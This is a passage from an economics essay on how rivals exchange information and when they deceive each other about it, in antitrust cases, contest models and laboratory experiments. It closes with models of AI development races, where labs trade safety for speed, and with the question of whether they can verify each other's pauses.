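- Data must be at least 45 days old on average, or at least 90 days old if it reflects production decisions.
- Any interested buyer in the United States must be able to purchase the reports on reasonable terms.

Critics quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stinks of Rotting Meat'* argue that the deal legalises price-fixing as long as large retailers can see the data too. They also point out that a subsidiary may continue its price reports largely unchanged. The Danish and Chilean evidence partly supports their doubts, since opening data to buyers helps only if buyers use it. Large grocery chains probably would use it, but their own customers may not benefit.

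Other cases concern software that recommends prices. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City hotels. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the hotels gave current, non-public prices and occupancy figures to a shared platform, knew their competitors were doing the same, and nearly always followed its recommendations. The court decided only that the claim could proceed. The Justice Department has also been settling its case over RealPage, whose software landlords use to set rents, and several states are still pursuing theirs.

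### Why contest signals look suspicious

An information exchange attracts suspicion when its data is current, specific to one firm and hidden from the public. The signals that help both firms in Chen's contest have all three features, because each concerns what winning is worth to a particular rival now and is seen only by its recipient. A top Justice Department official, commenting on Agri Stats, called it a red flag when companies give their closest competitors information they consider too sensitive for the wider market.

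Changing the signals to make them more acceptable to regulators may remove the benefit or fail to disguise the data. Publishing both signals, as in the newsletter example, reduces the firms' gain. Averaging two firms' data doesn't disguise it, because each firm can work out the other's figure from the average and its own. An independent intermediary could instead add random errors to each firm's data. The firms would still gain from these signals, but the errors alone would not make the exchange lawful, because an inaccurate signal can still influence a competitor.

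The kind of government order Chen proposes would be of limited help in Europe. The Commission says that competition law still applies when regulation encourages firms to share, and that firms should exchange no more than the regulation requires.

The suspicion is reasonable, because a contest can involve both wasted effort and price competition. EADS spent $200 million competing for the $30 billion tanker contract. If Boeing spent the same, and signals reduced both firms' spending by 9%, as in the example, together they would save about $36 million. If the same exchange also raised the contract price by 0.2% by making them bid less keenly, taxpayers would pay $60 million more.

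## Claims about accuracy that a rival cannot check

Exchanging noisy signals helps two rivals only if both know how noisy the signals are. Chen's spying paper assumes that each firm sees both accuracies before it competes. In practice, a firm that receives drug samples or a summary of test results may have only the sender's word for how much they reveal. Besides sharing or openly withholding, the sender can then promise a signal of accuracy 0.65 and secretly send noise, which is right only half the time.

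### Sending noise in secret

Suppose both firms in the example promise a signal of accuracy 0.65 and only one keeps its promise. The honest firm believes its rival, so it keeps to the earlier effort ranges, which end at 0.1225 (weak, saw "high"), 0.545 (weak, saw "low"), 0.79 (strong, saw "low") and 1.635 (strong, saw "high"). The cheating firm knows this and still receives a genuine signal about the honest firm.

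A strong cheat does best to spend 0.79, whatever its own signal. This beats every weak rival and every strong rival that saw "low". To be sure of also beating the strong rivals that saw "high", it would have to spend another 0.845. Even if its own signal is "high", the chance of meeting such a rival is only 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.325, so the extra wins are worth 0.65, less than the extra spending. If it spent only 0.545, it would save 0.245 but lose wins worth at least 0.35.

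A weak cheat does best to spend 0.1225, which is enough to beat only the weak rivals that saw "high". Spending 0.545 instead would cost it 0.4225 more and raise its chance of winning by at most 0.325. Spending nothing would save 0.1225 but lower its chance of winning by at least 0.175.

Before it sees its own signal, a strong firm that cheats has a three-in-four chance of winning, so it earns 2 × 0.75 − 0.79 = 0.71. A weak firm that cheats has a one-in-four chance and earns 0.25 − 0.1225 = 0.1275. The average is 0.419. The table compares this with the alternatives, including one in which the firm secretly reverses a signal so that the signal is always wrong.

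| What one firm does while its rival honestly sends 0.65 | Its payoff | Rival's payoff | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends 0.65 as promised | 0.306 | 0.306 | 1.1375 |
| Openly sends nothing | 0.3625 | 0.25 | 1.1375 |
| Promises 0.65 and sends noise | 0.419 | 0.306 | 1.025 |
| Promises 0.65 and sends a reversed signal | 0.794 | −0.069 | 1.025 |

Secret noise does not lower the honest firm's average profit as long as that firm believes the promise of accuracy, so the firm cannot use its average profit to detect the deception. The cheat wins as often as it would if it were honest, and it gains only by cutting its average effort from 0.569 to 0.456. A reversed signal does hurt the honest firm, because it leads that firm to relax or give up exactly when it should compete.

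### Why the wrong impression pays

Secret noise benefits a firm for the same reason as open withholding. It makes rivals more likely to mistake a strong firm for a weak one, or a weak firm for a strong one, and either mistake lets the firm win contests it would otherwise lose. With an effort of 0.79, a strong firm beats weak rivals whatever they have seen, but beats strong rivals only if they think it is weak. With an effort of 0.1225, a weak firm loses to strong rivals whatever they have seen, and beats weak rivals only if they think it is strong.

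Smaller deceptions are also profitable. If the true accuracy is t, and t is no higher than the promised 0.65, the cheating firm earns 0.794 − 0.75t. It therefore earns 0.0375 more by sending 0.60 instead of 0.65. This is a third of the gain from sending pure noise, but the deception is much harder to detect.

A rival that works this out will not believe the promise. If the rival expected an informative signal, the sender would gain by making it less accurate, so the rival expects a worthless signal and ignores it. If neither firm is believed, both return to earning 0.25, although both would earn 0.306 if each could check the other's accuracy. If only one firm can prove its accuracy and does so, the other earns 0.3625, the same as a firm that openly withholds its information. A firm therefore has little reason to make its own accuracy checkable unless its rival must do the same.

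### Penalties for a false accuracy

A penalty could make the promise believable. If a firm that cheats pays a penalty F with probability p, it loses pF on average. Sending noise gains the firm 0.1125 (0.419 − 0.306, both rounded), so pF must be at least 0.1125 to deter it. If an inspector catches one cheat in ten, the penalty must be at least 1.125, which is more than the whole prize is worth to a weak firm and twice the penalty needed to deter open withholding at the same detection rate. Deterring a reversed signal requires a pF of at least 0.4875.

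Cheating is hard to detect from a single signal because an honest signal of accuracy 0.65 is wrong 35% of the time. An inspector who later learns the true valuations could check 100 of a firm's past signals and accuse the firm if fewer than 58 were correct. This rule would catch about 93% of firms that sent noise and wrongly accuse about 6% of honest ones. Distinguishing an accuracy of 0.60 from 0.65 with similar reliability would take roughly nine times as many signals. Two firms competing for one large contract produce only one signal each, which is too few for such a test.

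Another option is to fine a firm for every wrong signal, whatever the reason. Noise is wrong 15 percentage points more often than an honest signal, so a fine of 0.75 removes the gain from sending it, and it also removes the gain from a reversed signal. But an honest firm would pay 0.2625 on average, leaving it with 0.044, far less than if the firms had exchanged nothing. Paying the fines to the rival would solve this, because two honest firms' payments would cancel out on average. But the recipient, the only one to see the signal, would then have a reason to report errors that never happened. To check its reports, a third party would have to keep a sealed copy of every signal, and the firms' true valuations would have to become known after the contest.

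Goltsman and Pavlov (2014), in *Communication in Cournot oligopoly*, repeat a point Ziv made in 1993 about firms that tell each other their costs. The cost figures come from internal accounts that no outsider audits, and a contract that punished a firm for misstating them might break antitrust law.

### When silence counts as bad news

Economists have a more hopeful theory for evidence that the recipient can check. In separate 1981 papers, Grossman and Milgrom studied sellers that can hide what they know but cannot misstate it. Buyers take silence as a sign that a seller has something to hide. The seller with the best news therefore reveals it, which makes silence look worse, so the seller with the next best news reveals it too. This process, called unraveling, can continue until only the seller with the worst news is silent, and buyers can then infer that news from its silence.

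The same logic can apply to competitors. Suppose that two firms are choosing how much to produce. Each has a cost per unit of 4, 10 or 16, with equal probability, and can prove its cost to the other. Each wants its rival to think its cost is low, because the rival will then produce less. Firms with a cost of 4 therefore prove it. A silent firm must then have a cost of 10 or 16, which averages 13, so a firm with a cost of 10 also benefits from proving it. Any firm still silent must have a cost of 16. Goltsman and Pavlov report that this result was proved more generally in 1990 by Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura, who showed that under standard conditions firms competing in quantities reveal all their costs in this way. Firms do this without committing to it in advance or being forced to by a regulator.

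Unraveling stops early if some firms cannot prove their costs. If half of the firms in this example have no proof, a silent firm may be hiding a high cost or may lack evidence. Firms with proof of a cost of 4 or 10 still disclose it, but a firm with a cost of 16 can stay silent, and the recipient will estimate its cost at 11.5. Unraveling also requires the recipient to know what evidence exists. Otherwise, a firm can show one favourable test result and hide the rest.

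Recipients may also be too trusting. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, cite laboratory studies in which people were not sceptical enough of silence, so senders with bad news often kept it to themselves. They also cite field studies of nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades in which businesses disclosed less than the theory predicts.

Unraveling is harder to achieve in contests because it needs everyone to agree on which news is bad. A firm competing on quantity always wants to seem efficient. In the all-pay contest, a firm wants to seem weak to a strong rival and strong to a weak one, but it does not know which kind it faces. In the two-valuation example, suppose that one firm has hard proof of its valuation and its rival expects it to stay silent. A direct calculation shows that revealing the proof gives the firm 0.5 if it is strong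 and nothing if it is weak, the same as staying silent. The firm therefore has no reason to reveal its valuation, and unraveling never starts. This fits Kovenock and colleagues' finding that silence by all firms remains an equilibrium even when they decide after learning their valuations. Unraveling can still occur in contests with luck and a clear favourite, like those of Ewerhart and Lareida.

Unraveling does even less to encourage accuracy. Suppose a firm could prove its signal's accuracy, and its rival treated any unproved signal as noise. In a product market, such suspicion hurts a firm that stays silent. Here it does not, because a firm whose rival knows its signal is worthless earns at least as much as one that sends a good signal. The rival would be right to treat the unproved signal as noise, and the firm would have no reason to change that.

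### Talk that costs nothing

Crawford and Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk, which the recipient cannot check, can still carry information if the sender and the recipient want similar things, and that it carries more the closer their interests are. A tourist can believe a stranger's directions because the stranger gains nothing by lying, but the interests of rival firms are seldom that closely aligned.

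Ziv studied two firms that announce their costs before deciding how much to produce. If each believed the other, both would announce the lowest possible cost, whatever their true costs, to make the other produce less. Both would then learn to ignore the announcements. Both would gain on average if they could commit to telling the truth, so the problem is credibility rather than a conflict over whether to share.

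Goltsman and Pavlov extend the result beyond the simple straight-line demand and constant unit costs that Ziv used. In their model, no cheap talk changes what the firms expect each other to produce, provided that three conditions hold:

- Every firm finds it worth producing something, whatever its cost and whatever it expects of its rival.
- One firm's cost gives no clue to the other's.
- Each extra unit that the rival produces lowers a firm's price by the same amount, however much either firm makes.

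More talking does not help. The result holds for any number of rounds of messages that the firms have fixed in advance.

Goltsman and Pavlov also show how each condition matters. If some firms have costs so high that they would never produce, they lose nothing by admitting it, and productive firms gain by setting themselves apart. If the rival privately knows something that only a low-cost firm also knows, the low-cost firm can use it as a password, which a high-cost firm can only guess. If demand is more complicated, firms may mind an unpredictable rival more or less depending on their costs, and so prefer to send different messages. Each exception depends on a particular feature of the market that two competitors could not count on.

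Cheap talk can convey more when there are several outcomes that both sides could reasonably expect. Goltsman and Pavlov point to earlier models of arms races and peace negotiations in which unverifiable messages carry information, apparently because different messages can lead the parties to different outcomes. In their own model, the firms' beliefs always lead to a single outcome, so the firms cannot use talk to coordinate on one of several.

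In the all-pay example, both strong and weak firms can gain by lying about their strength when the rival cannot check their claims. Suppose the rival treats a firm's statement about itself as if it were a private signal of accuracy 0.65. A strong firm would earn 1.21 by claiming to be weak and 0.88 by claiming to be strong. A weak firm would earn 0.38 by claiming to be strong and 0.21 by claiming to be weak. A rival that expected these lies could read every claim in reverse, but then every firm would want to tell the truth, and the reversed reading would be wrong.

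### What a mediator can restore

Goltsman and Pavlov find that a trusted go-between can sometimes get competitors to report honestly without checking their reports. In their example, two firms sell the same product at a price of 3 minus their combined output. Each firm's cost per unit is either 0 or 2, and neither can produce more than a fixed capacity. If this capacity is 0.9 and 70% of firms have the low cost, a low-cost firm always produces at capacity, while a high-cost firm produces less when it expects its rival to produce more.

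Without any communication, a high-cost firm earns 0.026. If the firms announced their costs and believed each other, it would earn 0.035 by telling the truth and 0.069 by pretending to have a low cost. It would therefore lie, and the announcements would be uninformative.

Now each firm reports its cost privately to a mediator, who makes a public announcement if both report high costs and otherwise stays silent. A high-cost firm that tells the truth learns its rival's cost either way, since silence means the rival's cost is low. A high-cost firm that lies makes a high-cost rival produce less, as before, but the mediator then stays silent whatever the rival reports, so the liar has to choose its output without knowing its rival's cost. It earns 0.032, less than the 0.035 it would earn by telling the truth. Low-cost firms also report honestly, and both kinds of firm earn more than they would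 without communication.

The mediator thus ensures that a firm that lies learns less about its rival. This deters lying only if the information is valuable enough. At least 63% of firms must have low costs when capacity is 0.9, and at least 75% when it is 0.8. Goltsman and Pavlov also show that with enough firms, the same scheme can work without a mediator.

Goltsman and Pavlov conclude that combining firms' figures, which competition authorities prefer for other reasons, can also make firms report more honestly. They cite a history of the Sugar Institute, a cartel of American sugar refiners that operated from 1928 to 1936, which suggests that its confidentiality procedures may have encouraged more honest reporting.

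The device would work less well in the contest example. Quietly withholding a firm's signal would not hurt it, because with only two possible signals the firm can earn just as much without reading its own. With the finer signals of Chen's spying paper, losing its signal would lower a firm's payoff by about 0.02. That gives the mediator some leverage, but the loss is small compared with the gains from misleading a rival. A mediator in a contest would probably have to verify the firms' reports, or at least produce the signals itself.

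### Changes that leave no trace

Some cases fall between full commitment and cheap talk because outsiders can see part of what a sender does. For example, many universities publish how many students received each grade, but employers cannot see how the university decided who got which. Lin and Liu (2022) study such senders in *Credible Persuasion*. They call a disclosure rule credible if the sender cannot gain by changing which cases receive which message while keeping the number of each message the same.

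In their first example, 30% of a dealer's used cars are good and 70% are bad. A buyer will buy only if the car is at least 50% likely to be good. The dealer would like to promise to pass all the good cars and three sevenths of the bad ones. Half of the cars that pass would then be good, just enough to persuade buyers, and the dealer would sell 60% of the stock.

The dealer earns 2 from any sale, and values an unsold good car at 1 and an unsold bad car at 0. A dealer who keeps the promise earns an average of 1.2 per car. If the dealer secretly fails all the good cars and passes an equal number of extra bad ones, the pass rate is still 60%, and the dealer earns 1.5 per car as long as buyers keep buying. Buyers who foresee this will not trust a pass. Lin and Liu show that no other rule would persuade them either, so the dealer sells nothing.

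Their second example has the same numbers, but the sender is a school and the recipient an employer. The school earns 2 when a good student finds a job and 1 when a weak student does. Keeping its promise earns it 0.9 per student, while swapping good students for weak ones would earn it only 0.6, so the employer can trust the school's grades without seeing how it awards them. This is because the school and the employer both gain more from a match when the student is good, whereas the dealer most wants to sell the cars that buyers least want. Lin and Liu prove that when the two sides' interests are opposed, as the dealer's and buyers' are, the sender cannot credibly convey any useful information. If the sender doesn't care about the true state and wants only a particular response, every rule is credible.

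Two rivals in a contest resemble the dealer and the buyer. With even odds, noise and a reversed signal each come out "high" half the time, just as an honest signal of accuracy 0.65 does. A regulator who published the share of "high" and "low" results would therefore catch neither deception. Uneven odds would not help, because a firm could adjust its noise to produce the expected mix. Checking the mix would stop only cruder cheating, such as always reporting "high", and even that would take a long series of signals.

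Outsiders therefore have to see how the test results relate to the firm's true valuations. They could inspect the test before the firm uses it, which is possible in a single contest, or compare past results with what the valuations turned out to be, which requires many contests.

### Paying to be believed

A firm that cannot prove its strength might demonstrate it by spending money in a way that a weaker firm would not copy. *Signaling in Contests* (Ifergane and Sela, 2017) examines this possibility when one firm's valuation is public and the other's is private. The firm with the private valuation can pay for a visible gesture before the contest. The gesture affects who wins only through what the rival infers from it.

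A costly gesture can work as a signal of strength when luck matters and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total effort. Suppose winning is worth 1 to the firm with the public valuation, and its rival's valuation is 4 with a probability of one in ten and otherwise 1. Without a gesture, a rival with a valuation of 4 earns 2.27. If it could show that its valuation is 4, the other firm would put in less effort and the rival would earn 2.56. A rival with a valuation of 1 would also gain from being mistaken for a strong one, but its payoff would rise only from 0.25 to 0.36. A gesture costing 0.11 is therefore enough to deter it, and leaves the strong rival with 2.45, which is still more than the 2.27 it earns without the gesture.

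Ifergane and Sela find that such gestures occur only when the strong type's valuation is high enough relative to the rival's and strong firms are rare enough. A strong firm gains little by proving its strength to a rival that already expects it. A weak firm might also want to reveal its weakness so that a strong rival would compete less hard, but the gesture required would cost the weak firm more than it would gain.

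In the all-pay contest, no firm reveals itself in this way. Suppose one firm's valuation is publicly known to be 1, and its rival's is private and equally likely to be 2 or 4. A rival with a valuation of 4 can guarantee a win by spending 1, so it earns 3 whether or not its valuation is known. A rival with a valuation of 2 earns 1.25 if its valuation is unknown and 1 if it is known, so neither type would pay to reveal its valuation. If the public valuation is higher than both possible private ones, the rival earns nothing either way and also has no reason to pay.

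Ifergane and Sela prove the all-pay result for these two cases, and argue that it also holds when the public valuation lies between the two private ones. Only one firm in their model has private information, and it signals its strength, whereas the claims that a rival cannot check in Chen's exchange are about accuracy. Their result still counts against using costly signals in place of verification, because such signals work only if the firm gains from being believed, and in the all-pay contest a firm often gains more from leaving its rival in doubt.

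### Commitment and checking in the laboratory

These theories assume that senders mislead whenever they can and that recipients see through them. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego tested both assumptions in an experiment with 384 students at New York University. They published the experiment as *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (2022), but the figures below come from the 2019 version.

Each pair of participants, a sender and a receiver, had an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The computer drew a ball, and the receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour correctly. The sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red, whatever the true colour. Before the draw, the sender chose a plan for how often each colour would produce each message, and the receiver saw this plan.

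The experiment varied how firmly the plan bound the sender and whether messages were verifiable. In some sessions the plan always determined the message. In others it did so with a probability of 80% or 20%, and otherwise the message came from a revised plan, which the sender made after seeing the ball and never showed to the receiver. When messages were verifiable, the sender could send a blank message but could not report "red" for a blue ball or "blue" for a red one. When they were unverifiable, the sender could send any message, whatever the ball's color.

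Each of the six combinations had four sessions of 25 paid rounds, with new pairs in every round. Fréchette and colleagues analysed the last ten rounds. They measured how informative the senders' messages were by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfectly rational receiver would have made. A correlation of 1 means the messages revealed the colour completely, and 0 means they gave such a receiver no reason to change the guess.

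| Chance that the plan binds | Verifiable, predicted | Verifiable, observed | Unverifiable, predicted | Unverifiable, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

With little commitment, the results were close to the two classic theories. Verifiable messages revealed almost everything, as unraveling predicts, and unverifiable ones revealed nothing useful. More commitment made unverifiable messages more informative, because a sender bound to a plan could promise to tell the truth some of the time. But it made verifiable messages less informative, because a sender could commit to staying silent about some red balls, so that silence looked less like bad news.

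The results departed most from theory when the plan always bound the sender, a case in which verifiability should make no difference. With unverifiable messages, the sender's best plan is to report "red" for every red ball and half of the blue ones, which leaves the receiver just willing to guess red. With verifiable messages, the sender can do equally well by sending the blank message in those same cases and reporting "blue" for the other blue balls. In the experiment, however, verifiable messages were more than twice as informative as unverifiable ones. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to "commitment blindness", meaning that some senders behaved as if their plans did not bind them. Such senders reveal everything when messages are verifiable, but send uninformative messages when they can lie.

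Commitment alone produced about two thirds of the predicted information, even though the software enforced every plan perfectly. This result matters for proposals in which an industry association or a regulator binds firms to a disclosure rule but does not check what they send.

The sessions in which the plan bound the sender 80% of the time most closely resemble the case of a firm that promises one accuracy and delivers another. With unverifiable messages, the senders' published plans had an average correlation of 0.43 with the ball's colour. When the same senders could secretly revise their plans, the correlation fell to 0.02. With verifiable messages, secret revisions raised the correlation from 0.83 to 0.99, because a sender with a red ball now had a strong incentive to show it.

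Receivers paid close attention to the sender's plan when it always applied and very little when it seldom did. But in the sessions closest to cheap talk, every receiver whose guesses did not fit rational updating was too trusting, according to the supplement to the published article (2022). In an additional version with two messages and binding plans, receivers also reacted to a message's wording, beyond its value as evidence. When the evidence favoured red, they guessed red 62% of the time if the message was "red" and 38% of the time if it was "blue".

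The sender in this experiment always wanted the same guess and was not competing with the receiver, so the results do not show how rivals in a contest would behave. Companies also have more at stake than students playing for $2 a round, and can hire people to examine a rival's claims. But the experiment suggests that a firm that secretly sends noise could profit for some time, since many people revise their promises once nobody can see them do it, and some recipients keep believing those promises.

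## When the race carries a risk of disaster for everyone

A company racing to build a powerful AI system may waste its money if it loses, as in a patent race, but it may also skip safety work and cause an accident that harms its rivals and everyone else. In the welfare formula from the first section, all the harm from effort falls on outsiders. Such a disaster would also cost the competitors their future profits, so they have a selfish reason to hold back. Researchers have used several formal models to study whether information about rivals strengthens or weakens that reason.

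### What teams know about one another

Much of the later work builds on a simple model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

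A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is called enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster. A high μ means that teams tend to differ a lot in capability, so cutting corners seldom changes who wins.

If two teams have an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, and neither knows any capability, including its own, both choose full safety and there is no risk. A team that gave up a little safety would raise its chance of winning by half that amount, but it would also risk disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway.

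If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability, so weaker teams choose lower safety levels. The stronger team always wins, and its capability averages 4/3, so the winner's safety level averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 1/3.

If both capabilities are public, the weaker team takes no precautions. The stronger one gives up just enough safety to stay ahead, so its safety level equals its lead, up to the limit of 1. The risk of disaster is now 5/12.

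The limit explains the whole difference between 1/3 and 5/12, because a lead of 1.5 makes the winner no safer than a lead of 1. The stronger team's lead also averages 2/3, so without the limit the winner would be equally safe in both cases. This equality resembles the one between full knowledge and no knowledge in the all-pay contest, although here cutting corners hurts a team only if it wins.

The table shows how the risk changes with the other features of the race, using Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

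| Race | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the second row, public knowledge makes a small risk about seven times larger. When teams know only their own capability, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which requires both teams to be weak. When teams know both capabilities, the winner is dangerous whenever the capabilities are close, which happens much more often.

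The ranking reverses in the third row. Halving enmity doubles the safety that a known leader can maintain with a given lead, because its rival has less reason to chase it, but raises the safety of a team that knows only its own capability by just a third. Armstrong and colleagues summarise their finding as "more information means more danger", but they note this exception, which arises when enmity and μ are both low. With five teams, information has little effect compared with the number of competitors.

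Knowing nothing is always safest in this model, but nobody can choose to know nothing. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to this position, because they knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. A company that has built several generations of leading systems has learned a good deal about its resources and the problem's difficulty. The model also assumes that capability is either known exactly or not known at all. Armstrong and colleagues suggest adding uncertain information about capability, but they do not solve that case, so the model cannot show whether a noisy signal would be better than silence or full disclosure.

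### How much luck decides the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the smallest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the rest of the model for two states but add luck. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where e is now the base of natural logarithms and m is the race's decisiveness. When m is 0, the race is a coin toss. When m is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. As m grows without limit, the model turns back into the earlier one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two countries choosing between a race and a moratorium, uses the same kind of rule, with greater uncertainty about the technology playing the part of low decisiveness.

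Two states that know they are equally capable and have an enmity of 1 each win half the time. If one gives up a small amount of safety, it puts that amount at risk in the half of cases it would have won, but raises its chance of winning by m/4 times that amount, where m is decisiveness. The two effects balance when safety equals 2/m. Equal rivals therefore take full precautions when decisiveness is 2 or less, but choose a safety level of only 0.1 when it is 20.

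Solving the same conditions for unequal rivals gives the following risks of disaster when both capabilities are public and enmity is 1.

| Decisiveness | Equal capability | Capabilities 0.5 apart | Capabilities 1 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| 6 | 67% | 52% | 19% |
| 20 | 90% | 59% | 14% |

Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that public knowledge thus has opposite effects, because rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart but sacrifice safety to win when they learn they are close. Close matches also raised effort under the public signals described earlier, but here rivals make the extra effort by reducing safety.

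At an enmity of 1, a large gap makes the race safer only because the leader becomes more careful. With a decisiveness of 6, the leader's safety level rises from 0.33 against an equal rival to 0.95 against a rival one unit behind. The laggard's safety level falls from 0.33 to 0.20, but the laggard seldom wins.

Emery-Xu and colleagues report a simulation comparing public and private knowledge, with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44. Public knowledge is less risky when decisiveness is below 6 and more risky when it is above 6. As luck plays a larger part, close rivals whose capabilities are public quickly become more careful, because giving up safety no longer helps them much, while states that know only their own capability keep cutting corners if they suspect they are behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues also show that states are never worse off knowing nothing than knowing only their own capability.

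The value of 6 applies only to that simulation. With the same enmity and μ but no luck, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49% in both cases, so public knowledge again adds no danger at that extreme. It would still add danger if μ were larger. With an enmity of 0.5 and no luck, the formulas imply that public knowledge is riskier once μ exceeds 1.67. Emery-Xu and colleagues print a condition that would put this threshold at 2.42, apparently because it has a cube where the formulas imply a square.

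They also consider the case where the loser's safety affects the risk of disaster, as it would if both sides ran dangerous tests during the race. This makes the race riskier whatever the states know, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution.

A wide gap between rivals may not always lower the risk of disaster. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a laggard does not use a risky technology until it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the same three researchers found in related work that a larger gap raises the risk when the rivals are very hostile.

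### Missiles, satellites and the bomb

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with Cold War cases. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965, the United States had more than 1,000.

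The Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in the same month as Khrushchev's boast, a public demonstration that nobody could doubt. The United States, which was close behind, made its own programme a priority and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons and avoided provoking a race.

These cases are weak evidence for the theory. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate particular combinations of secrecy and closeness, and other explanations are possible. South Africa was not close to the superpowers in nuclear technology, and much of the American missile programme went into building more of a known weapon, which the model does not cover. The missile case does show that a rival's inability to check a claim can matter a great deal. In an earlier draft, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggested that the Soviet Union might have prevented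 the race by credibly sharing its true capabilities.

Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important results on fission. By 1942, American and British officials were much more confident that a bomb would work, and secrecy and spending had increased. In the model, openness would have been safer at the start of such a race and secrecy near its end. To apply this, a government would need to know which stage the race was in, and according to the draft, hype can make progress look more certain than it is.

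The states in this model do not decide what their rivals learn, and the draft leaves voluntary disclosure and spying to later research. The model therefore ranks three information conditions but does not show which one would arise if states could disclose or spy.

### Learning late that a rival has stopped

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Hassabis answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but thought such a pause would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange and examines how quickly each firm must learn that the other has stopped.

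In their model, two firms improve their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The hazard, or the rate at which disaster strikes, depends on the more advanced firm's technology. Disaster ends both firms' profits, but the danger disappears once both have stopped.

When each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, neither continues past the point where the hazard outweighs the profit from getting further ahead. If one firm stops there, its rival will stop too, because it no longer gains by continuing alone. Suppose a firm's progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time, and the hazard starts at 0.1 and grows at a rate of 0.4. If the rival's progress lowers the firm's profits by the same proportion however advanced the firm is, both firms stop after about four units of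 time.

News may take longer in practice. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. The news arrives at rate ω, so the average detection lag is 1/ω. Until it arrives, a firm cannot tell whether its rival is still racing.

Their main example begins when the race has already become too dangerous to be worth continuing. The hazard is constant at 1, so a disaster would come after one unit of time on average. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.25, and firms discount the future at a rate of 0.1. For each unit of current profit, a firm's future is worth:

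- 1/0.1 = 10 if both firms stop now.
- 1/(0.1 + 1 − 0.5 + 0.25) = 1.18 if both race until disaster strikes.
- 1/(0.1 + 1 + 0.25) = 0.74 if it stops and its rival never does.

If a firm stops first and its rival will stop when it hears the news, the first firm gets 0.74 + 9.26ω/(ω + 1.35). This value lies between 0.74 and 10, and equals 1.18 when the rate ω is 1/15. When ω is below 1/15, racing forever is an equilibrium because neither firm gains by stopping alone, though there are also equilibria in which both firms stop. When ω is above 1/15, both firms stop in finite time in every equilibrium.

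A cutoff of 1/15 is easy to meet. It means the news takes 15 units of time on average to reach the rival, while disaster strikes after one unit on average if the race continues. The news would then arrive before the disaster only one time in 16. Stopping is still worthwhile because a safe future is worth more than eight times as much as a race.

Even when news travels faster, each firm may wait for the other to stop, because each would prefer to stop second. When ω is 1, the first firm to stop gets 4.68, while a firm that keeps racing until it learns that its rival has stopped gets 6.88. Fudenberg and Koh show that this wait shrinks roughly in proportion to the detection lag, because a firm gains only a small advantage by holding out when the lag is short.

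The cutoff falls as the hazard rises, so more dangerous technology makes cooperation easier. This result depends on the danger ending when development ends. In an extension, Fudenberg and Koh let the technology remain dangerous after both firms stop developing it. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every level of technology then prolongs the race, because firms that already expect a disaster have less future to protect. This version may better describe AI systems that stay in use after a pause.

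### Doubting that a rival would ever stop

So far, each firm has known that the other responds sensibly to danger. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm may instead be a type that never stops. They measure trust by the odds that a rival is rational, meaning the probability that it is rational divided by the probability that it is not. Odds of 0.09 correspond to a probability of about 8%.

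Rational firms could cooperate in two ways. They could both stop on an agreed date, or one could stop first and hope that the other follows when it learns of this. In either case, a firm whose rival never stops loses 1.18 − 0.74 = 0.44 by stopping. For stopping to be worthwhile at odds of 0.09, it must therefore gain the firm at least 0.44/0.09 = 4.84 when its rival is rational.

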